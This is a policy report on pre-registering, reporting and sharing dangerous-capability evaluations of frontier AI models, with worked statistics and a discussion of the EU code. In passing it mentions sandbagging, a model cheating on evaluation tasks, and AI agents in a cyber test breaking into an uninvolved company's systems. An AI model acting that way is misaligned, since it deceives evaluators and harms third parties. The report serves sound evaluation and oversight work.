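# Pre-registration and data sharing for dangerous-capability evaluations across AI developers

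## What dangerous-capability evaluations are and what registration and sharing would change

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, or help a person do it. Most of these tests concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and a model's ability to carry out AI research or undermine human control. Companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) run the tests before release and use the results to decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with what safeguards. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all published frameworks that tie test results to such decisions, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body.

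Nobody can tell from a model's design what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Declare and Justify* that training brings out abilities the developers did not build in one by one, so they have to test a model to find its abilities, and even then they may miss some.

Developers mostly choose their own dangerous-capability evaluations, run them on their own schedule and write up the results themselves. Several proposals would require them to file test plans in advance, get the plans approved, report the results, or share the results with competitors. These measures address different problems, which arise at different points in an evaluation, though people often discuss them as one package.

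### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose the question is whether a model could take over a company's computer network without a person guiding each step. Work begins with a threat model: an account of who might attack, with what skill and resources, by what route, and with what damage. Domain experts usually help to write it, and it settles much of what comes later. If the worry is an inexperienced attacker, for instance, the prompts should read like an inexperienced person's. The British government's testing body, in the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, suggests taking them from recorded conversations with such users. (That piece dates from before February 2025, when the body was still the AI Safety Institute.)

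Testers next need a set of tasks. They cannot let a model attack a real company, so they use proxies, safer tasks that stand in for the dangerous one. In cybersecurity the simplest proxy is a "capture the flag" challenge, in which the model must exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve something hidden there. A larger proxy is a cyber range, a simulated network that the model must attack in many linked steps. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the AI Security Institute's April 2026 test of an Anthropic model on a range with 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control of the network. The institute estimates that people would need 20 hours to finish it.

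Biology evaluations require other proxies. If experts believe that novices can't make a weapon because they lack laboratory skill, testers can measure how much a model helps novices carry out harmless laboratory procedures. The most direct version is an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. In an example from the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on types of evaluation, one group has the model and the control group has only web search.

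Then the testers use prompting, tools and extra training to bring out the most the model can do, which is called elicitation. They build a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions during a test. They also try to get past the model's safeguards, because they can't tell from a refusal what the model knows. Weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe. If testers tune their prompts on the same tasks they later score, the result is inflated, so the AI Security Institute uses separate tasks for tuning and scoring.

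The run follows a protocol, the full set of procedures for choosing items, prompting the model and scoring its output. In the AI Security Institute's test, Claude Mythos Preview made ten attempts at the range, each with a budget of up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). It completed the whole attack in three attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Performance was still rising at the budget limit, and the institute expects more tokens would have raised it further. A score therefore describes a model in a particular harness with a particular token budget, and anyone reusing it needs to know all three.

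Scoring a cyber range is easy because each step is either complete or not. For written answers, a second AI model often does the grading, using a rubric by domain experts, and testers compare a sample of its grades with human ones. Either way, the score is more uncertain than it seems. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, where the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%. The same kind of calculation for three completed attacks in ten independent attempts gives an interval of about 11% to 60%. These intervals also don't capture the limits of the test itself. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the AI Security Institute does not claim that the model could break into a well-defended company.

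Someone must compare the results with a threshold, the level of capability at which a developer has committed to stronger safeguards. Thresholds are usually descriptions rather than numbers. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model counts as "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for its coming model, GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level.

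Astra scored 100% on a benchmark (a standardised test) of writing attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried about contamination, where test material ends up in a model's training data, and built a replacement from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Experts also had the model attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke through both. No score on any of these tests marks where "Critical" begins. OpenAI reached its finding by judging the evidence as a whole. The finding may well have been right, but outsiders had no threshold to check it against.

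The last step is the decision on release. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, strengthened its safeguards, and then released the model, at first limiting its most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. On 3 September it published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card, or model report, sets out a model's test results and safeguards. Within three weeks, OpenAI had revised the card to correct a set of health scores affected by a misconfigured test and to add caveats about what its alignment tests could establish.

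If Astra had failed the tests, the conclusion would have been harder to defend. Barnett and Thiergart list the conditions that must hold before failure at the proxies can count as evidence of safety. The threat model must include every important route to harm. Any model that can do the real task must also be able to succeed at the proxy. And the testers must have elicited the model's capabilities at least as well as an attacker could. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests are generally not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

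### Who runs the tests, and why several may test one model

Developers test their own models, and third-party evaluators and government AI institutes often test them too. Third-party evaluators are independent of the developer, though they commonly work with its cooperation. Government institutes include the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, and developers frequently supplied it with versions whose safeguards they had reduced or removed. An international network links ten members that do such work or support it: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

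More than one organization tested GPT-6 Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results from Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI but used three test suites of its own. On the suite with the largest change, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while its predecessor solved 34. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest class. That result points to a limit on Astra's ability, which OpenAI's benchmark result could not show because the score was perfect.

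A second test can be useful for several reasons. An outside tester has less money at stake in the result than the developer does. Government testers can draw on secret intelligence about threats, and CAISI's agreements allow for testing in classified environments. An institute can also run the same range on several companies' models, which is how Claude Mythos Preview was compared with its rivals. Some second tests are replications, which repeat a test to check whether its first result was right.

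But a second test can also be redundant, meaning that its result adds nothing to what an existing, accessible result already supports. If a company keeps the first result private, the second tester can't rely on it, and repeating the test isn't redundant. When a release date is near, time spent on redundant tests leaves less for questions that are still open. The AI Security Institute described three tiers of testing: automated checks that take a few days, partly manual work that takes one or two weeks, and expert probing and uplift studies that can take several weeks. Testers move to the next tier only if the results in a lower one are concerning or surprising.

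### Four measures and the problems they address

Pre-registration means filing a time-stamped test plan before running the test, without needing anyone's permission. It is a remedy for selective reporting. A developer that tries many tasks, prompts and scoring rules can publish only the flattering results, or decide after seeing a score that it is not worrying. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends registering the categories of harm, the rate of harmful behaviour that the test should be able to detect, the sampling strategy and the decision criteria. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks for registration earlier, before anyone builds the evaluation, with the rules its makers will use to include or exclude tasks. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, offers a protocol for both registration and reporting.

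If a developer registered its evaluation plan in advance, readers could compare what it set out to measure with what it published. But elicitation proceeds by trial and error, so a plan strict enough to constrain testers may also stop them from finding what a model can do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a government network, accepts that testers will revise their plans as they go. Its *Best Practice* (2026) asks them to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

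Under advance approval, a test may not start until an outside body has accepted its plan. This is mainly meant to prevent harm caused by the test itself, which has already happened. In July 2026, AI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no part in the test. In a less serious case, Astra discovered two previously unknown flaws in real software during OpenAI's benchmark runs, and OpenAI then had to start disclosing them to the software's maintainers. Filing a plan would not have prevented either event, because filing alone doesn't stop a test from going ahead.

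An outside reviewer might catch a poorly contained test before it runs, but review would cause delay. Slow review could leave developers with less testing before release, or push them towards tests too mild to need a permit. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which proposes registration and review for high-risk AI research in general, cites ethics boards and drug trials as precedents. It acknowledges that both are slow and presents automation as a possible way to speed up the review. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies eventually submit a risk assessment, including their plans for evaluations, before a large training run. The run would not go ahead unless the regulator was satisfied. This comes close to requiring advance approval for tests, although the permit would cover only the training.

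**Reporting the result.** Officials and the public cannot question a release decision if they never see the evidence for it, and a duty to report addresses this lack of oversight. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act imposes such a duty, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) examines its implementation a year after passage. A reporting rule specifies little about the quality of reports, however. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed in consultation with 23 experts, proposes a standard for what model reports should disclose about chemical and biological tests.

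Good reports would let outsiders judge whether a developer's conclusion follows from its results. The objection is that a developer can satisfy the rule with a long but uninformative document, since it still chooses the tests and writes the report.

**Sharing with other developers.** Sharing among developers is the measure that could reduce repeated testing, because reports to a regulator may stay in the regulator's files, where other developers can't use them. "Mandatory sharing" means any legal duty to give test results to a named recipient, whether that is the public, a regulator, a government institute or other developers, so a law can require it without any exchange between companies. One company's score cannot simply replace another's, because their models differ. Developers are more likely to be able to reuse task sets, human baselines, and scores that allow comparison with a model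 already judged safe.

If developers exchanged these, each could spend its testing time on unanswered questions. But they would also give trade secrets to competitors, and some of the material is an information hazard, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm. *The Singapore Consensus* lists methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a system as potentially too sensitive to share. The usual lists of recipients also leave out competitors. ISED distinguishes three audiences for results: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer or owner of the tested system. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores Anthropic's policy at 90% for sharing results with relevant parties, which are the public, government, Anthropic's staff, its board and the trust that helps oversee the company.

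As of December 2026, a brief search of policy sources, but not statutes, had found no jurisdiction that combines advance approval of dangerous-capability evaluations with sharing of results among developers. In the United States, the federal framework for testing models' hacking abilities is voluntary (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a legislative proposal from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, assumes that no federal law requires a risk evaluation before release. China has an approval registry for generative AI, but it covers models, not test plans. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) suggests dangerous-capability tests only as a possible further condition of approval. The closest working example of the combination is the European Union's rules for testing chemicals.

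## Which tests are repeated and when one result can replace another

Two companies that sell the same chemical can rely on one study of it. AI developers can rarely do this because their models differ. But much of the work behind a score depends little on the model, so other testers can reuse it. This includes work on attackers, tasks, and the human performance used for comparison.

### What different parties repeat

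Threat models are the easiest part to reuse. An account of how an inexperienced attacker might try to make a nerve agent mostly covers the attacker, the materials and the steps, so it is useful to every developer. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) calls this kind of material "model-independent information", meaning data and research that are not tied to a specific model but can inform the assessment of several.

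An existing threat model can replace most of the drafting, but each developer still has to check it against its own product. A company that lets the public download its model must assume that attackers can remove the safeguards, while a company that only offers a chat service has to consider other routes of attack. A new ability may also open a route that nobody had described.

Evaluators can also reuse task sets across companies' models, as the AI Security Institute does with its cyber range. An existing task set can replace a new one as long as it is still hard and uncontaminated. Once GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on OpenAI's benchmark of known software flaws, evaluators could learn nothing more from it about Astra or any stronger successor. Each additional user of a task set also makes a leak more likely, which raises the risk of contamination. Evaluators try to prevent contamination with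 canary strings, distinctive text that helps developers find test material and filter it out of training data.

A human baseline is the score people get on the same tasks as the model. It doesn't depend on which model is tested, and it is expensive to collect because it takes experts' time. A second developer can reuse a baseline if the tasks, time limits and tools match those in its own evaluation and if the people tested had the skills assumed in its threat model.

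It also needs to know whether those people had help from an AI. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* that many capability thresholds refer to an increase in human abilities without specifying whether the baseline is AI-assisted. They also cite interviews with 16 people who have run uplift studies, in which shifting user baselines came up as a recurring problem. A baseline from 2023, when the participants used an ordinary search engine, may not describe people in 2026, when search engines routinely show AI-generated answers.

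Uplift studies are the hardest to reuse because the result is a difference between two groups that holds for one model, one kind of participant, one set of tasks and one setting. Kelly and colleagues recommend fixing the model version throughout the study and limiting the conclusion to the people and tasks studied. A study of biology students using one model provides very little evidence about trained chemists using another.

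A second developer that reused the first developer's control group would save about half of the recruiting but lose the benefit of random assignment, which is meant to ensure that the groups differ only in their access to the model. An earlier control group may have had different participants and worse search tools, in which case the measured difference would combine the model's effect with the effects of those other changes. The second developer can reuse the protocol, tasks and scoring rubric without this problem.

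A finding of danger is also easier to reuse than a finding of safety. If a study shows that a model gave novices substantial help with a dangerous task, the developer of a clearly stronger model can reasonably assume that its model would help them too, and can add safeguards without running a new study. If the study finds no effect, that developer learns almost nothing about its stronger model.

When two parties test the same model, one result may completely replace the other. This is simplest with an open-weight model, whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download. If two laboratories confirm that they have identical files, the second has little reason to repeat a sound test by the first. With a closed model, the second laboratory depends on the developer to tell it which version it is testing.

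Repeating a test can be worthwhile even when the model is identical, because its behavior can vary between runs. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models. The researchers found that an agent (a model that acts through tools) often produces different outcomes on the same task under identical conditions. They run each task five times and warn that a single run can significantly overestimate or underestimate performance.

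Repeating a test is most useful when there have been few attempts. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of its ten attempts at the cyber range. If a second party ran ten more under the same conditions and also saw three successes, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would narrow from about 11–60% to about 15–52%. After several hundred attempts, another ten would be redundant.

When the two models are different, a developer can at most argue that its new model's risks are acceptable because it is weaker than a model whose risks have already turned out to be acceptable.

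### What has to match before a result can be reused

Before a government institute relies on a developer's result instead of repeating the test, it needs to know that the model version, safeguards, elicitation, harness and scoring match its own question.

Developers keep changing a model after they first test it, so a result from an early version may understate what the released version can do. Under the Commission's code, one model may have many versions, with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards, and a developer that compares models must compare single versions.

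Testing a model without its safeguards estimates what an attacker could get by bypassing them or stealing the model, while testing it with safeguards checks whether they hold. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that neither test can replace the other. A model that refuses every dangerous request may be acceptable as a monitored service but unsafe to release for download.

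In early 2025, Bowen and colleagues found that companies rarely tested a model both with and without its safeguards, and that governments and third-party evaluators mostly tested it with them. That finding is now out of date, because the US institute CAISI often receives versions with reduced safeguards. But two tests of "the same model" can still look like duplicates when they measure different things.

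Labels for model versions can also mislead. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its models without defining the term precisely, and models that Meta tested "without guardrails" still refused some requests. Anyone reusing such a result needs to know how often the model refused.

Elicitation, including the token budget, has to match the threat. Under the European code, testers must bring out a model's abilities at least as well as the attackers in the relevant scenario could. A result from simple prompting might be good enough for a threat model about novices, but it would not be enough for one about a well-funded group that can give the model extra training.

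GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a result can depend on the harness. ARC-AGI-3 tests general problem-solving, not dangerous capabilities, by putting a model into unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports two scores from the same day. Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness, which favours no company, and 99.9% on its Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context (the text it has in view while it works).

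Both scores are valid. The foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure for comparing Astra with a rival, while 99.9% is the better estimate of the most Astra can do. Dangerous-capability evaluations usually need the higher figure, because attackers can choose whatever software works best. An institute that reused 62.7% as an estimate of Astra's limit would have been too low by about 37 percentage points.

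Different scoring rules can produce a gap of similar size. Over the same runs, Mythos Preview completed the whole cyber range in 30% of its attempts but completed 69% of the steps on average. If one company reports completed attacks and another reports steps, nobody can compare their models until someone rescores the records.

All of this assumes that the second party can find out what the first one did, which it usually can't for public benchmark results. *Evaluation Cards* examined 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to run the test again. The maximum length of the model's output was missing in 95.6% of cases. For benchmarks that test agents, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run were missing every time.

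Developers' own reports were the least complete. Where both a developer and an outside party reported on the same model and benchmark, the outside reports included 16.6% of the basic fields on average, and the developers' reports included none. These figures cover benchmarks of all kinds, and a regulator may receive fuller records than the public. But they suggest that a duty to share scores would do little to reduce repeated testing unless it also covered the settings.

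### "Similarly safe or safer" models under the European code

The safety and security chapter of the European code has a rule for the argument by comparison. Developers sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter.

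A developer that wants to use the rule must first pick a "safe reference model" for a particular risk, such as cyberattacks. The English text in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* sets three conditions for the reference:

- It was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or it has been through the code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
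- The developer has "sufficient visibility" into its architecture, capabilities, tendencies, safeguards, and the tools and access it has.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

The developer then compares its new model with the reference. The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk, and several duties no longer apply, if three conditions are met. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the harm to occur. The new model must score no higher than the reference on light-weight benchmarks of both general ability and the specific danger, although the developer may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. Finally, the developer must know of no other difference that could materially raise the risk.

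| Duty | Ordinary model under the code | "Similarly safe or safer" model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own evaluations | Applies | Still applies |
| Evaluation by independent outsiders before release | Applies, unless the developer searches and finds nobody qualified | Does not apply |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Applies | Does not apply |
| New model report every six months | Applies to the developer's most capable models, with some exceptions | Does not apply if the model has this status for every identified risk |
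| Public summary of the model report | Applies where necessary to assess or reduce the risk | Does not apply |

The rule mainly reduces outside testing and reporting. The developer must still assess the risks, run its own tests, including the benchmarks for the comparison, and justify its use of the rule in its report to the AI Office. A different part of the code covers repeated assessments of one model over time, and it lets developers skip repeating the parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate.

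Google, for example, could use Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was on the market before July 2025, as the reference for a small new model of its own. Google would know how both models work, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wouldn't need an assessment under the code, provided Google had no other reason to think the older model's risks were unacceptable.

A company would find it much harder to use a competitor's closed model as its reference model. It could run benchmarks through the competitor's public service and compare the scores, but it would probably not know the architecture or how the model behaves without safeguards. The code presumes sufficient visibility only if the developer made the reference model itself or has all the information it would need for a full assessment, including the parameters. Few companies would give their parameters to a rival. The public summary of the competitor's report won't provide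 the missing details, since companies may remove sensitive commercial information from it.

An open-weight reference model solves only part of this. The developer has the parameters but still needs the rest of the information, and if the model came out after July 2025, the AI Office must have received a report on it. A developer may rely on less information if it can show that it has sufficient visibility into the model, but it must then allow a wider safety margin for what it doesn't know. The rule therefore probably reduces testing within companies much more than between them. To change this, a sharing law would have to require companies to share far more than scores with each other.

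The rule also rarely applies to the models that cause the most concern, because a new frontier model normally beats its predecessors on general benchmarks and so fails the comparison. It benefits smaller and cheaper models. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, described the clause as broad and said it was one reason the code concentrates on frontier models.

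This seems like a sensible use of testing time, but the comparison has weaknesses. The benchmarks must meet the code's general standards for evaluations, yet the appendix does not expressly require the same harness for both models. If the developer ran the older model with a better harness, the comparison could hide a real increase in ability. Equal scores also mean little when both are close to 100%. The requirement to use benchmarks that are at least state of the art ought to rule out such tests, but only if someone notices that they have become too easy.

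Negligible increases could also add up to a non-negligible one over several models. The appendix does not expressly prevent a developer from using the second model as the reference for a third, and the third for a fourth, as long as each has completed its assessment. The safest way to apply the rule would be to keep comparing new models with the original reference.

If a reference model loses its status, perhaps because someone discovers a danger that the original tests missed, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped. One mistaken assessment can still affect several models before developers stop relying on it.

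### Is repeating a test a waste?

The public record of AI benchmarks rarely shows multiple organizations running the same test on the same model, which is when sharing results would save a lot of work. In *Evaluation Cards*, only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark.

This doesn't count duplicated dangerous-capability evaluations, which concentrate on a few frontier models, whereas the collection contains 5,816 models, many of little interest to a second tester. It also can't include results that developers and governments keep private. To count duplicates, we would need them to list the tests they had run in enough detail to tell a redundant test from a replication. Without that count, any estimate of the savings from sharing is largely a guess.

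*Evaluation Cards* found 181 cases in which more than one organization had reported the same metric, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold. Across all model–benchmark pairs with more than one reporting party, the share was only 7.2%, so the rate of disagreement depends heavily on which results count as comparable. The threshold also does not account for chance variation. Some of the disagreements will have harmless causes, such as a different setting, but a reader who saw only one of the scores would not know that they disagreed.

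Evidence from other fields gives more reason to repeat important studies. Kelly and colleagues cite evidence that only about half of published claims in the social and behavioural sciences replicate with the same pattern when researchers collect new data. They also cite an estimate that around a quarter of articles in fields that require authors to share data and code contain non-trivial coding errors. These figures are more relevant to uplift studies, which depend on human participants and many choices by the researchers. Neither figure transfers directly to a cyber range, where a computer can check each step.

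A simple formula shows how much a second test can add. Take a model that really is dangerous, and suppose that each of two tests fails to detect the danger with probability p. If the tests' errors are independent, the chance that both miss it is p × p. But errors often occur together, and the correlation r measures how strongly. An r of 0 means no correlation, and an r of 1 means that whenever one test misses the danger, so does the other. The chance that both miss it is then

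p² + r·p(1 − p).

The second term is the covariance of the two errors, which is the probability added by their tendency to occur together. With p = 0.2, a single test misses the danger 20% of the time. Two tests both miss it 4% of the time at r = 0, 12% at r = 0.5 and 20% at r = 1. The second test therefore reduces the chance of a miss by (1 − r)·p(1 − p), which is 16, 8 and 0 percentage points for these three values of r.

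These numbers are illustrative, not measured. They also assume that an alarm from either test is enough to act on, which makes false alarms more common. If each test wrongly flags a safe model 5% of the time, two independent tests will produce at least one false alarm almost 10% of the time. That increase may be acceptable when missing a dangerous model could lead to a biological attack.

Under the formula, "repetition" can mean rerunning the same test or building a new one. A second team that uses the same tasks, harness and grader can catch a fault in the first team's run, such as a misconfigured tool, but not a fault in the test itself, because it has copied that fault. A second team that builds its own test can catch both kinds of fault. Similarly, if every developer borrows a threat model that leaves out an important route, all of their tests will miss that route.

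Two separately built tests can be wrong for the same reason, such as sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability during an evaluation. A model that can recognise tests in general might sandbag on both, and another test of the usual kind would then be of little help. The European code requires testers to guard against sandbagging.

Some shared tests have turned out to be faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark in which models repair real software. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of its problems that models often failed, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. At least 59.4% of these had flawed checks that rejected correct solutions. The 138 problems made up 27.6% of the benchmark, so the flawed ones were about one in six of all its problems. OpenAI also found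 that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training.

Flawed checks make a model look weaker than it is, while prior exposure to the benchmark makes it look stronger. Flawed checks are more worrying in a dangerous-capability evaluation because they can hide a danger. Even if ten organizations had run this benchmark and obtained the same score, they could all have been wrong for the same reason.

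Epoch AI, a research group, had a similar experience with FrontierMath, its set of advanced mathematics problems. Its June 2026 revision, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42% of all the problems. The Princeton researchers found wrong answer keys in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. They had been measuring whether agents can predict their own failures, and a wrong key made an agent look overconfident when it had confidently solved the task. When they removed the known errors, almost every agent scored better at predicting its failures.

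None of these three benchmarks tests for dangerous capabilities, so they don't show how common errors are in tests that do. But those tests have far fewer readers, so their error rates are unlikely to be lower.

 

The popularity of those benchmarks also helped expose their faults, which is the best argument for sharing task sets. When many people use a test, someone is more likely to notice that a correct answer has been marked wrong, and one repair then benefits everyone. A developer that keeps its test private may never learn about the error.

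Sharing also frees up time that testers could spend on better elicitation, but the improvement would have to be large to make up for the loss of independence. Suppose two separately designed tests each miss a danger 20% of the time and their errors are independent, so both miss it 4% of the time. If the teams switch to shared tasks and the correlation between their errors rises to 0.5, each test's miss rate would have to fall to about 7% to keep the chance that both miss it at 4%.

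Developers lose little by sharing human baselines, settings and the results of sound runs on identical models. A common task set makes it easier to compare models and find errors in the tasks, but a second tester should also add some tasks of its own, as Irregular did with Astra.

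## Registering an evaluation plan before the run

Before relying on an existing result, a second tester needs to know how many other results there were. If a developer runs a test ten times and reports one run, the score can mislead even when the model version, harness and scoring all fit the second tester's question. Pre-registration can reveal such omissions.

### How leaving out runs makes a model look safer

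Suppose a model can solve half of all dangerous tasks of some kind, such as exploiting software flaws, and its developer tests it on 20 of them. The most likely score is 10, but the actual score will vary by luck. The chance of exactly x successes is C(20, x) / 2²⁰, where C(20, x) is the number of ways to pick x tasks out of 20. Adding the terms from x = 0 to x = 6 gives the chance of six or fewer successes, which is 60,460 / 1,048,576, or 5.8%. About one run in 17 will therefore make the model look as if it solves 30% of tasks or fewer.

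Now suppose the developer does ten independent runs with fresh tasks each time and publishes the lowest score. The chance that at least one run produces a score of 6 or less is

1 − (1 − 0.058)¹⁰ ≈ 45%.

With 20 runs it would be about 70%. The developer hasn't falsified anything, because the published run really happened. If it had pooled its ten runs, the overall score across all 200 tasks would have been between about 43% and 57% in 95% of cases.

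In real runs, luck alone will produce a smaller spread than this if the developer reuses the same tasks. But if the developer also changes the prompt, the harness or the grading rule between runs, it adds differences unrelated to luck, and the gap between the best and worst scores can grow. This may happen without any intent to deceive. A team that gets an alarming score may look for a configuration error, find one, and run the test again, while a team that gets a reassuring score has less reason to look.

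A company that sells a cybersecurity product might prefer a high score. By symmetry, the highest of ten runs has the same 45% chance of reaching 14 out of 20 or more.

If the developer had registered a plan to pool the results of ten runs, a reader could see that a report of only one run was missing the other nine. This only works if the developer files the plan before the first run and someone later checks the report against it.

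### Which choices matter

The number of runs is easy to fix in advance, but scoring rules are harder because testers don't always foresee what a model will do. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, publishes a "time horizon" for each model it tests. This is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR reported a time horizon of 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or over 270 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated.

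The highest value is more than 20 times the lowest. A developer could have published only one of the three, whichever it chose, and described it truthfully. METR published all three and did not consider them robust.

A registered scoring rule would have stopped a tester from choosing the most convenient value afterwards, but it wouldn't have shown which rule was right. Counting a cheating run as a failure makes sense if the question is whether the model can do the task as intended. If the worry is that a model can break out of the limits people set for it, a run that exploits a flaw in the test may be the most informative one. Testers who hadn't thought about cheating also wouldn't have registered a rule for it. In a case like this, reporting every value is better than reporting only one.

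The wet-lab trial that Hong and colleagues reported in February 2026 shows a different use of advance planning. Access to an AI model had no significant effect on the trial's primary endpoint, the outcome that researchers name beforehand as the main test. The researchers also gave a post-hoc estimate of 1.4 times uplift, which they made after the results were in. Someone writing a headline could say either that AI gave no measurable help with laboratory work or that it made people 40% more successful.

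The labels help a reader weigh the two results. The primary endpoint was a test that could have come out either way. The researchers chose the analysis that produced the 1.4 after they had seen data, so the estimate is a good hypothesis for the next trial but weaker evidence in this one. It may still matter to a developer, because failing to detect a difference isn't the same as showing that there is none. When the possible harm is a biological weapon, a developer might reasonably add safeguards based on a post-hoc estimate. The developer should report that estimate, but not as the trial's main finding.

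Experiments with AI agents offer far more of these choices. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Vaccaro (2026) tested whether language models show anchoring, the tendency to let an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it. She ran 2,430 versions of the experiment, varying the model family, the system prompt, the questions, how the number was presented, how far it was from the answer, and how outliers were handled. Some versions showed strong anchoring, some none, and some the reverse. A researcher could pick three models that agreed and present them as a robustness check.

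Vaccaro attributes the problem to a combination of low cost and high flexibility. Researchers who study people also have many choices, but they must recruit and pay participants for each new attempt. A standard benchmark is cheap to rerun, but its tasks and scoring are fixed. An experiment with agents can be both cheap and flexible. Many dangerous-capability evaluations are just as flexible, since testers build their own harness and write their own prompts. They are often more expensive, though, and the cost of long runs, such as those on the AI Security Institute's cyber range, somewhat limits how many times testers can retry to get the result they want.

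One registration template requires researchers to state the exact model version, the sampling settings, the token and retry limits, and the prompts word for word. If an AI model grades the answers, they must also name that model and give its prompt. They must decide in advance whether to count a refusal as a failure, try again or drop the item. This choice matters a lot for dangerous tasks because a well-safeguarded model may refuse often.

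The template also requires researchers to describe their pilot work, including how many prompts and models they tried before choosing the registered ones. Trying many prompts isn't misconduct, but the researchers may have chosen the final one because it produced the result they expected. Without this disclosure, a developer could test configurations until it found one with results it liked, then register only that one.

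### The PREP-Eval procedure

PREP-Eval, the protocol by Carro and colleagues, is the most detailed proposal for registering AI evaluations. Its structure comes from CRISP-DM, a data-mining procedure that a consortium developed in the late 1990s. The table applies the six phases to an imagined test of whether a model can attack a network without help.

| Phase | What the testers do | In the network example |
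|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals and objectives | State the purpose and the measurable objectives; list resources, constraints and risks | Find out whether the model needs stronger safeguards, by estimating how often it completes the attack |
| 2. Evaluation design | Compare methods, justify one, and specify the analysis | Choose a cyber range; count completed attacks and completed steps |
| 3. Project plan | Write the plan and register it (step 3.2) | Ten attempts with one harness and a stated token budget |
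| 4. Data collection | Set up the test, run pilots, collect and clean the data | Repair a broken tool during the pilot, then run the ten attempts |
| 5. Data analysis | Explore the data, carry out the planned analysis, check its robustness | Calculate the success rate and its interval; look for cheating |
| 6. Conclusions and review | Draw conclusions, review the process, decide what to do next, complete the registration (step 6.4) | File the results with every change to the plan |

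At step 3.2, the testers submit their decisions so far to a time-stamped repository, leaving out sensitive or irrelevant details such as the names of team members. At step 6.4, they add a final report that includes the prompts, scoring rubrics and statistical models, and explains each departure from the plan. These two filings are the recommended minimum. Testers can also keep every intermediate version in a version-control system, which would show when they changed the plan.

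A team can file its plan publicly or privately, and a private filing can go to a secure third party or a review board. Public filing discourages teams from running a study first and registering it afterwards, because an outsider might comment on the plan and ask for a change that a finished study can't accommodate. A review board that can insist on small changes has the same effect, but a private filing that nobody outside the company reads does not.

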